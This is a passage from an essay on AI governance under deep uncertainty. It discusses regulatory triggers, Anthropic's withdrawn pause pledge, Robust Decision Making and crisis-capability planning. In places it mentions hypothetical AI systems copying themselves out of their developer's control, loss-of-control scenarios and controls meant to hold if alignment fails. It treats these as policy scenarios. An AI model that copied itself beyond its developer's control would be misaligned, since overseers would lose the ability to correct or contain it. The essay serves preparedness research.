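- more money and staff for government testing, including a reserve of outside experts for emergencies;
- stronger protection against theft of AI models;
- legal definitions that an agency can update.

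California's vetoed bill SB 1047 shows why it matters how easily rules can be updated. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law, whereas an agency could have changed its own rule much faster. But letting an agency set the threshold would also give unelected officials more power over who has to comply.

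Winter and Bullock think the burden on companies would be negligible, and that governments should therefore be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on such preparation. They argue that the stakes are high enough to justify the cost of even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. This goes too far, because an option is worth only the harm it helps to avoid, compared with the alternatives. In the waiting example, even a perfectly reliable warning is worth at most 4.1 units, and a warning that comes half the time is worth at most 2.1.

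Higher stakes would raise those figures, but they would also strengthen the case for acting immediately. If the harm under fast progress were 1,000 instead of 100, and assurance still removed 40 per cent of it, building now would be better than a half-reliable option whenever fast progress had more than a 2 per cent chance. High stakes alone cannot justify waiting. Winter and Bullock give a better reason to wait, which is that early rules may be badly designed and hard to remove. They cite a 1992 American law on home recording, which personal computers made largely obsolete almost as soon as it passed. This is a good reason to delay detailed rules about systems that nobody has built, but a weaker reason to delay audits, which Winter and Bullock support anyway.

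The proposal also assumes that a government with more capacity will use it well. Critics may object that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. If the preparation led a government to impose strict limits needlessly in a tenth of slow cases, the average loss in that branch would rise by 3 units, three times the direct loss from preparing. Winter and Bullock accept that abuse is possible and rely on oversight by elected politicians. They also leave wider emergency powers out of their plan, because a government could use them to punish a company for lawful behaviour. This omission makes the plan safer, but officials might still lack the power to act quickly when a warning comes.

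### Limiting development until the regulator learns more

Under radical optionality, AI development continues while governments prepare. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) reaches a more restrictive result using a mathematical model of one regulator and one developer. As the developer works on a technology, it learns privately whether the technology is likely to be beneficial or harmful. Whatever it comes to believe, it wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same belief, perhaps because other people would bear some of the harm. The regulator does not know what the developer will discover or how quickly, and nobody can undo the research.

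The regulator looks for the system of taxes or subsidies with the best worst-case result. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a simple system achieves this: a fixed fee to take part, no further tax on research up to a certain level, and a hard limit at that level. Without a tax on each extra step, the developer stops early only if it receives bad news, and news bad enough to stop the developer would also persuade the more cautious regulator to stop. The hard limit is for cases in which the evidence makes the developer confident enough to continue but would not convince the regulator.

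Suppose a technology has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, and each stage of development has a 50 per cent chance of revealing any harm. After one stage without bad news, the chance that the technology is harmful is still about 18 per cent. A developer that accepts risks of up to 40 per cent carries on, while a regulator that accepts no more than 10 per cent would want to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that when optimism grows gradually and weakly like this, a wide range of other policies produce their worst results, including no regulation and a constant tax on each unit of research. In some versions of the model, the regulator's possible loss is then unlimited. This pattern is plausible for AI if the main risk is a rare disaster, because each year without one makes developers more confident.

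If the regulator is also learning, the best limit changes as the regulator's own beliefs change, and it should not change merely because the developer says it has become more confident. A government therefore needs its own experts and its own access to evidence, which Winter and Bullock also want it to build.

The result supports having a firm limit that can move with evidence, but not any particular limit on AI today. Koh and Sanguanmoo calculate the limit by assuming that the regulator and the developer start with the same probability that the technology is beneficial. People with opposed forecasts would start with different probabilities and so choose different limits. The model also leaves out rival developers in other countries, and the limit can hold back a technology that the developer has good reason to think is safe.

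### Do triggers bind the people who set them?

A trigger helps only if someone acts on it. In the waiting example, w is the chance that the warning comes in time multiplied by the chance that the government or company then responds. If 80 per cent of warnings come in time and people always act on them, building now beats waiting when the chance of fast progress is above 29 per cent. If people act on only 60 per cent of those timely warnings, the threshold drops to 17 per cent.

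Anthropic's pause pledge is the best-known test of such a commitment. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set levels of AI ability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by a researcher who had joined the company, presented such policies as the concrete proposal that campaigners for an AI pause lacked.

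Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. GovAI describes the competition as a collective action problem, in which no company wants to pause alone. It also reports that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if it must then stop.

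The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. They may well do so, because the company has less reason to play down a risk if admitting it does not force a pause. But a candid report only protects people if someone else can act on it.

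Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier written a report in favour of if-then commitments, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have taken the policy to mean "binding ourselves to the mast". In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety pledges.

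Karnofsky is right about the text, but his defence confirms that the trigger is weak. A later edition of the policy lists five revisions between September 2023 and April 2026. A promise that a company can rewrite this often gives little assurance about how it will act in a crisis several years away. AI companies do sometimes pause, as OpenAI did several times in 2026, but outsiders cannot plan around pauses that each company starts and ends at its own discretion.

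Mengesha argues that the problem extends beyond any one company. Safety policies focus on preventing disasters and include little about how companies, governments and operators of essential services would respond together if prevention failed. One reason he gives is that everyone shares the benefits of a good response, while the burden falls on those who slow down or pay for standby capacity. Companies also value ambiguity, because a published trigger weakens their position in negotiations and limits what managers can do. Indicators need constant upkeep, and false alarms damage their credibility. Uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation even harder. In experiments based on climate change, groups stopped contributing enough to avoid a catastrophe when they did not know where the danger point was.

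As a remedy, he proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would choose a set of possible crises, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It might find, for example, that a developer's plan relied on a cloud provider shutting down certain computers within an hour, while the provider's own plan allowed a day for legal review.

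The basic version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, and it could begin in one country or between two allies. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they cannot carry out, or that having plans might create false confidence. A registry of empty plans could be worse than none if others relied on them instead of preparing for themselves. Exercises would expose some empty plans, but only a penalty would change the incentives that led Anthropic to drop its pledge.

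Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act on their declared triggers. The bond would have to exceed what a pause would cost the company. Someone outside the company would also have to decide whether the trigger had occurred, since the bond would give the company another reason to deny it. Nobody has yet tested such a registry for AI. Until a government or an independent body can enforce triggers, a planner should assume that companies will ignore some timely warnings, which strengthens the case for building cheap assurance now.

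## How can a plan be tested against many possible futures?

The success of a plan to fund assurance now and add strict limits after a warning depends on how much harm AI would do, how well evaluation works, and whether the warning comes in time, all of which are uncertain. Three branches cannot cover all the combinations. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000, uses computers to test plans against hundreds or thousands of combinations. Its users look for a plan that performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures.

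Users of robust decision making (RDM) start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas analysts often agree on a forecast first and then look for the best plan. Because RDM doesn't require an agreed forecast, people with opposed forecasts can work on the same analysis. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when both experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised.

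### How Robust Decision Making works

An RDM study has five steps, which its users repeat as they learn more:

1. *Frame the choice.* Decision-makers and analysts list their goals, the available actions, the uncertainties, and a model of how actions lead to results.
2. *Run the plans.* A computer works out how each plan performs under many combinations of assumptions.
3. *Find the failures.* Analysts use "scenario discovery" algorithms to find a short description of the futures in which a plan misses its goals.
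4. *Revise.* The group designs new plans to deal with those failures, often by adding a trigger for a later step.
5. *Compare trade-offs.* Decision-makers see what each plan gains and gives up, and then choose or start again.

Analysts call the use of a model *exploratory* when they run it to learn what follows from each set of assumptions, without treating any one set as the forecast.

Suppose an analyst doubts two figures in the loss table. The harm without any measure could be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and the assurance programme could remove 0, 20, 40 or 60 per cent of it, which makes 24 futures. Strict limits always remove 80 per cent of the harm, as in the fast branch, and the costs stay at 5 and 30. The government considers a total loss of 60 or less acceptable.

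Doing nothing is acceptable in 16 of the 24 futures, assurance in 18 and strict limits in all of them. The analyst then looks for what the six failures of assurance have in common. The condition "harm of at least 60 and effectiveness of at most 20 per cent" covers six futures, including five of the six failures. Raising the harm threshold to 80 leaves four futures, all failures, but misses the other two failures. Scenario discovery algorithms have to balance simplicity and accuracy in the same way.

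The description suggests a revised plan in which the government funds assurance immediately and adds limits whenever harm would otherwise reach 60 or more. Adding the limits in a rush costs 32. If the warning always comes in time, losses under this staged plan never exceed 57, so it is acceptable in all 24 futures, and it costs only 5 if AI turns out to be harmless. The plan is no better than assurance alone if the warning never comes in time, and it then fails in six futures. The next round of testing should therefore treat the warning as uncertain too.

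### A climate policy tested in 1,611 futures

The main example in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) is an early study of this kind, published in 2000. Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as taxing carbon, by comparing a tax alone, subsidies alone and a combination of the two.

Their model simulated a varied population of energy users who choose between technologies and learn from one another's experience. It had thirty uncertain inputs. Data fixed some quantities closely, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide (280 parts per million). Others had only a plausible range, such as the sensitivity of economic growth to energy costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

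There were far too many possible combinations to run, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent them. All of them reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their projections of emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Robalino and Lempert then varied the five inputs that most affected the choice of policy and calculated each policy's regret in every future.

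They found that the combined policy can do better than the tax alone if energy users have different preferences and if new technologies become much cheaper as more people adopt them, people learn a great deal about a technology by using it, or both. They also mapped how the result depends on two disputed probabilities, that climate change does great damage and that the economy departs from textbook assumptions about learning and costs. The combined policy is preferable when both probabilities are moderate or large, so officials can support it without agreeing on exact figures. The last step of the method is to search the full range of assumptions for cases that contradict the recommendation.

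Planners have since used RDM for larger decisions. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes how seven American states worked together to make the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable to water problems. According to Lempert (2016), the analysts tested strategies across 24,000 possible futures and judged them on 26 measures, including water supply, energy, recreation and the environment. The resulting strategies combine early steps with guidance on how to change them later. The analysts could run the tests on a hydrological model that their client already used.

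### Why measures of robustness disagree

"Robust" has no single definition, and a plan that is robust by one measure may do badly by another. The table applies four measures to the 24 invented futures.

| Measure | No new measure | Assurance | Strict limits | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with a loss of 60 or less | 16 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Futures with a loss of 40 or less | 12 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
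| Futures with a regret of 10 or less | 10 | 17 | 14 | 21 |
| Largest regret | 55 | 55 | 30 | 20 |

If the staged plan is excluded, strict limits are the most robust choice on the first and last measures, and assurance is the most robust on the other two. When AI turns out to be harmless, limits lose 30, which is acceptable under a fixed standard of 60 but is a large regret because doing nothing would have lost 0. The staged plan does well on three measures but comes last on the other, because in dangerous futures the government pays for both assurance and limits and so loses at least 49.

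RDM practitioners often choose the measure as part of the first step. Decision-makers should probably agree on it before they see any results, because otherwise each side can choose the measure that favours the plan it already wanted.

### Robust satisficing

Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. *Robust satisficing* means choosing the plan that is good enough across the widest range of futures, or across the widest range of probability assignments that fit the evidence. It is appealing because a plan that is best under someone's favourite forecast may be disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad examine two challenges to robust satisficing.

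The first is that the rule may depend on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. Calling assurance 75 per cent robust because it succeeds in 18 of 24 futures gives every future the same weight. Operations researchers acknowledged in 1972 that their measure of robustness leads to the same choice as equal probabilities would, if every acceptable result is worth 1 and every other result 0.

The weights matter in the example, because the analyst can change the answer by adding futures without saying how likely they are. By the regret measure, assurance leads strict limits by 17 futures to 14. If the analyst adds harms of 120 and 140 to the list, there are 32 futures, and strict limits lead by 22 to 19.

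Some people count probability assignments instead of futures. Leonard Savage objected that someone who gives probabilities to rival probability estimates ends up with a single estimate. For example, equal weight on a 10 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of fast progress amounts to a 20 per cent chance. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this assumes one of the estimates is correct. Some philosophers think that incomplete evidence justifies only a range. If so, no single estimate within the range is correct, and a weight on part of it is not the probability that the correct estimate lies there.

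The two philosophers are unsure how persuasive this reply is. Writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails when analysts count futures, as they usually do in RDM, because exactly one future will happen. The objection seems right for such counts. Analysts can still use the counts, but they should state the weights and check whether the ranking changes under different ones.

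The second challenge is to explain why a plan should be good enough in many cases rather than best in many cases. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed the latter standard in the 1960s with his *domain criterion*, which selects the action that is best under the largest share of probability assignments. Simon's reason for satisficing applies to a search in which people examine options one at a time and stop at the first good one. It does not apply to RDM, because decision-makers there compare all the candidate plans side by side.

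Mogensen and Thorstad draw on voting theory for a better reason to prefer robust satisficing to Starr's rule. If each probability assignment is a voter, Starr's rule is like an election in which everyone votes for one favourite. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone, so the mixture wins. If someone then offers two versions of the mixture and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax wins with 40 per cent against 30 for each version. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable. Most supporters of one version would approve of the other too, so offering both would do no harm. This matters for policy because almost any plan can be divided into slightly different versions.

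The protection works only if the standard of acceptability stays fixed when actions are added or removed. RDM studies commonly use regret as that standard, so adding an action can change the choice between the others, as it can under minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold. They add that a catastrophe nobody could have prevented is still a catastrophe, even though regret would be zero. Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in retrospect.

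A fixed threshold also deals well with the "hopeless" branch, in which AI does the same great harm whatever the government does. Every plan fails there, so the branch cannot change the ranking. But with a fixed threshold, a loss of 61 counts the same as a loss of 1,000. A plan that often fails narrowly could therefore rank below one that fails rarely but disastrously. Someone worried about extreme harm would need a second, much higher threshold or a separate check on the worst losses.

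Robust satisficing could also approve a dominated plan if both it and the plan that dominates it were acceptable in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this by treating acceptability as only a necessary condition, so decision-makers can still discard dominated plans. Approval voting may be better than voting for one favourite, but they leave open whether other voting methods, some of which need no threshold, are better than both.

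In the later *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, Thorstad defends RDM as a practical procedure for institutions rather than a definition of the right choice. London's planners, for instance, had to decide how high to build a flood wall along the Thames to last until 2100. A wall that was too low could let the city flood, one that was too high would waste taxpayers' money, and climate models could not give reliable local predictions. An institution can carry out a long analysis, makes decisions collectively and has to explain them, and Thorstad thinks RDM suits all three. This defence avoids much of the dispute over probabilities, but a practical procedure needs evidence that it works.

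### Do scenarios improve decisions?

The best test would be to compare how plans turned out decades later, but this is not yet possible for long-term policies made with RDM. Researchers have instead studied how people choose when they use the tools.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and great uncertainty. One group used a decision tool that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, and the other used a version with forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose robust strategies, meaning those that performed well over the full range of uncertainties. The researchers attribute this largely to that group focusing more on worst-case futures.

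The result shows that presentation can change choices, but not that the scenario group chose better. If reliable probabilities had been available, extra attention to the worst case could have led people to give up too much for protection, as maximin can. The experiment most strongly supports using scenarios when decision-makers already have reason to distrust the forecasts.

Other evidence is limited. By 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenario planning, yet Phadnis (2017) reports that an extensive literature review found only three experiments on whether the method influences managers' judgement. All three used students. Two examined whether scenarios affect confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

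*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) assesses scenario discovery through behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that such studies concern how people use and perceive the tools today, not the long-run results.

Researchers also disagree about how much experiments can show about a process that depends heavily on its setting. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, 2022) argues that experiments can still be valuable if researchers distinguish direct replications, which repeat a procedure, from conceptual ones, which test the same idea in another way. For AI policy, a useful conceptual replication would present the same evidence about AI to officials in the form of either scenarios or forecasts. It would also need to test groups,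 because a result about individuals may not apply to a ministry.

### Simulating AI policy

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends simulation models of this kind to AI governance researchers. A model could vary how quickly AI speeds up its own development, how fast companies adopt it, how well evaluators detect danger, and how foreign developers respond to limits. Analysts could then search for combinations of these conditions under which a proposed law fails.

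The main obstacle is that nobody has a validated model of how AI policies affect harm. Robalino and Lempert could reject any set of assumptions that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic growth and energy use. A model of AI policy could be checked in part against past growth in computing power or the spread of earlier software. But no past record shows how fast progress will be once AI does most AI research, or how much catastrophic harm a safety rule prevents.

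Testing a plan against more futures does not help if they all share the same mistaken assumption. In the invented example, strict limits are acceptable in all 24 futures because every future assumes that limits remove 80 per cent of the harm. If development moved abroad and limits removed only 20 per cent, they would be acceptable in just 8. An analyst who had never considered relocation could test a million futures and still find strict limits acceptable in every one. If several governments relied on the same model, they would all make the same mistake.

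Exploratory models of AI are therefore better for finding the assumptions a plan depends on than for measuring how often it will succeed. The drop from 24 futures to 8, for example, gives both supporters and opponents of strict limits a reason to investigate relocation.

### Testing government preparations against AI crises

Planners can also test preparations without a simulation by asking experts to judge them against written scenarios. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried this in a small pilot, borrowing a method from defence and homeland security. In their method, a capability is something a government can do, such as shutting down a deployed AI system.

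They argue that preparing for the most likely crisis can leave a government unready for the one that occurs. Pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. Specifying what a government must be able to do in a crisis may be easier than estimating how likely the crisis is. For example, officials can already ask who would detect an AI system that copied itself to rented computers, which agency would be in charge and what legal power that agency would need.

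The pilot covers four classes of threat. Three either-or questions define each class. Their answers can combine in eight ways (2 × 2 × 2), and each combination has one scenario.

| Threat class | Questions that define the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Is the AI in few hands or many? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use AI for this purpose? Does the AI act without human approval? |
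| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Is the AI in few hands or many? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the AI in few hands or many? Does it act without human approval? |

When several scenarios fit one combination, the researchers preferred the more severe ones. The design implies 32 scenarios, but the paper gives totals of 28 and 29.

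For each capability and scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates, and then gives two ratings from 1 to 3:

- **Applicable.** Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- **Deployable.** Could a competent government provide it in time without special preparation?
- **Necessary.** Would the response fail without it because nothing could realistically replace it?
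- **Effectiveness.** This runs from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis.
- **Externalities.** These run from ordinary financial and operational costs to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

The scales are coarse because a few raters can rank capabilities more reliably than they can score them precisely. Five decision rules then turn the ratings into priorities. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets that rule's conditions.

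| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Highest effectiveness, no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, with only financial and operational costs |
| Load-bearing | At least partly effective, with no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

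"No-regret" here means something looser than zero regret against the alternatives. A capability can pass even if it costs more than the harm it prevents, because the rule doesn't compare that harm with the capability's budget.

Most of the rules produced nearly the same order. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under almost every rule. Under the decisive-only rule, however, institutional mobilisation met the conditions in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while the ability to contain deployed AI systems scored highest, at 32 per cent. Coordination is therefore useful in many crises but seldom ends one, whereas containment is needed less often but can end a crisis.

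If a full study confirmed the order, a government could begin preparing before it had agreed on how cautious to be. But the rules are defined in ways that overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent tests would be. Any scenario that counts under the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule should also count under no-regret, and any that counts under worst-case also counts under load-bearing. A broadly useful capability has an advantage under most of the rules.

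The raters judged that governments could not readily improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities they examined. The gap between what the scenarios required and what governments could provide without preparation was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could do more. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were useful and irreplaceable. By the raters' definition, the response would fail if any one of these were missing, so a government that had prepared only 11 might have gained little.

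Mengesha and colleagues treat their specific ranking as tentative. They listed 65 capabilities but rated only 13, each at most twice, and did so themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. Where no government has ever acted, a rating of effectiveness is an informed guess. The worst-case scores rest on only the seven scenarios that threatened human existence. The researchers also tried using language models as raters, but they say such ratings need checking against expert judgement before anyone relies on them. Even a complete set of ratings would only rank the capabilities by priority. Officials would still have to decide how much to spend and when to start, and audit what their own government can already do.

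The choice of scenarios can also bias the ranking. In the United States, 12 of the 15 National Planning Scenarios concerned terrorism. If capabilities were scored by the share of scenarios in which they helped, one that helped only against terrorism would have scored 80 per cent, while one that helped in every other kind of disaster would have scored 20 per cent. The scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and still shaped the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

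The researchers make this bias easier to see by fixing the either-or questions in advance, but they accept that another team would have drawn up different scenarios. They give every scenario the same weight, so the choice of scenarios determines how much each kind of future counts, as probabilities otherwise would. This is a practical example of the first challenge to robust satisficing.

The bias matters particularly to people who disagree about AI timelines. The researchers compared their scenarios with five possible worlds the British government had described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of them, but most fitted the rapid-progress world, "Take-off", and only 14 per cent fitted the slow one, "Slow Burn". Someone who expects slow progress could fairly object that the ranking held under five decision rules but was tested against hardly any of the futures they consider likely.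 A fairer test would add scenarios from the slow world and check whether coordination still came first.

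## Which measures do people with opposed forecasts both support?

In April 2025, two widely read publications gave very different forecasts for AI. The scenario *AI 2027* described AI systems taking over AI research and soon surpassing humans. The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expected AI to change society about as gradually as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to rebuild their work around a new tool.

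In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor joined Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, to set out their shared views. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft after he, Larsen and Kapoor spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

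### What the joint essay agrees on

The essay uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They think strong AGI would have to learn from long use in the real world, which limits how fast anyone can build it. The other three expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research.

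Their expectations for the next few years were much closer. They all thought AI would soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, and none would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but that if it arrived within a decade, AI would no longer be a normal technology.

The essay endorses these measures whichever forecast is right:

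- research on alignment (training AI to behave as people intend), together with controls that would work even if alignment failed;
- keeping today's AI from running critical systems on its own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions;
- mandatory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers;
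- government experts who can evaluate AI and follow its spread;
- a fast flow of information to the public about new capabilities and safety incidents, so that no company can automate AI research in secret.

The two sides disagree about how to control very capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as one useful protection among several. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree for weaker systems, but they expect the other protections to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They also think it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI that has passed rigorous safety checks, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a job for people. The essay takes no position on licensing, open-weight models or a pause in development, which probably divide the two sides most.

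### How the two sides have moved since

The forecasts are now further apart. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that AI would surpass top experts before 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the joint essay's statement that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views less. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself repeatedly, and that people should take this possibility seriously. He and Kapoor had already accepted in the joint essay that such self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

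In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will gather evidence on subjects including AI self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. They want *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to become the central defence against AI risks.

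Both sides therefore want to know how far AI is automating its own development. Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI companies measure this in a standard form, but warn that a company may be reluctant to do so alone because of competition and how regulators might react.

### Other lists of measures for every timeline

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the phrase "no regret" in a March 2025 newsletter to describe four measures he had advocated: outside evaluation of AI, government monitoring of AI's economic effects, investment in chips and electricity, and better security at leading AI companies. He argued that all four would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040 (Clark 2025, *Import AI 405*).

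RAND's forecasting report has a similar list, which includes government expertise, evaluation, tracking of AI progress, international forums, and safety research at AI companies. Sarma and colleagues expect these investments to last because the institutions and skills they build do not depend on one kind of AI technology.

| Measure | Joint essay | Sarma and colleagues | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
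| Independent evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government expertise in AI | Yes | Yes | Economic monitoring only |
| Alignment or safety research | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Public information about safety incidents | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| International forums | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Laboratory security | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Chips and electricity | Not listed | Computing infrastructure, in a separate list | Yes |

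Independent evaluation has the widest support. However, the lists are not fully independent evidence, because Sarma and colleagues thank both Kokotajlo and Narayanan for feedback on the RAND report. Laboratory security has less support across the two camps than Clark's phrase suggests.

Investment in chips and electricity is the most doubtful of the shared measures. It could make fast progress more likely, so someone who fears fast progress could reasonably regret it.

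The other measures are also more accurately called "low-regret" than "no-regret". In the loss table, even assurance wastes money if progress is slow and does too little if it is fast. Clark wrote that his four actions would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that many of their recommended preparations might not be ready in time under the shortest forecasts, so they advise governments to begin immediately and favour actions they can complete quickly.

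Other RAND researchers have looked for agreement on broader aims. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to establish that way of living. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper for Fudan University, highlights its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid losing their capacity for self-determination. People could accept these aims whatever their forecast and still disagree about how to achieve them. For example, an American official might think stability requires staying ahead in AI, while a Chinese official thinks it requires catching up.

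In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats, whatever course AI takes. They explicitly leave out restrictions on the pace of progress, the measure that most divides the two camps.

### Why agreement is different from dominance

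People can agree on a measure even if it does not dominate the alternatives. The table gives the expected losses for three people who accept every number in the loss table but have different forecasts.

| Chance of fast, middle and slow progress | No new measure | Assurance | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 64 | 43 | 42 |
| 15%, 25%, 60% | 20 | 16.5 | 33 |
| 5%, 0%, 95% | 5 | 8 | 31 |

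The first two people could sign a statement supporting assurance, since both expect it to do better than no new measure. But the first would slightly prefer strict limits, and the third would refuse to sign. Agreement depends on who takes part and which alternatives they discuss. The joint essay had few authors, all of whom already took some AI risks seriously, so it isn't evidence that people who oppose any new AI rules would accept the same list.

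Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for supporting transparency also differ from those in the loss table, which assumes that AI does no harm if progress is slow. They expect ordinary AI to cause serious harm through discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. If assurance prevented enough of this harm to justify its cost, even the third person should support it. Nobody has reliably measured how much of this harm audits prevent.

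In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that the two camps agreed on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the US federal government had yet to take concrete action on these measures. They suggest that such measures need legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict AI companies.

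### How restricting AI could weaken resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with many people who fear fast progress mainly about *nonproliferation*, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. These policies include export controls on chips, licences to build or release powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

They first object that such limits will not last. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no similar bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known and the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most capable AI is at most a few months ahead of what the public can use. Keeping dangerous abilities from everyone else would therefore require increasingly strict controls, perhaps including government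 approval for publishing research.

A society that relied on these limits could be badly prepared when they failed. With fewer developers, more products would depend on the same few models and share their faults. Shared faults in Microsoft Windows let worms spread through many computers in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models closely. Governments might also neglect defences closer to the harm, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software.

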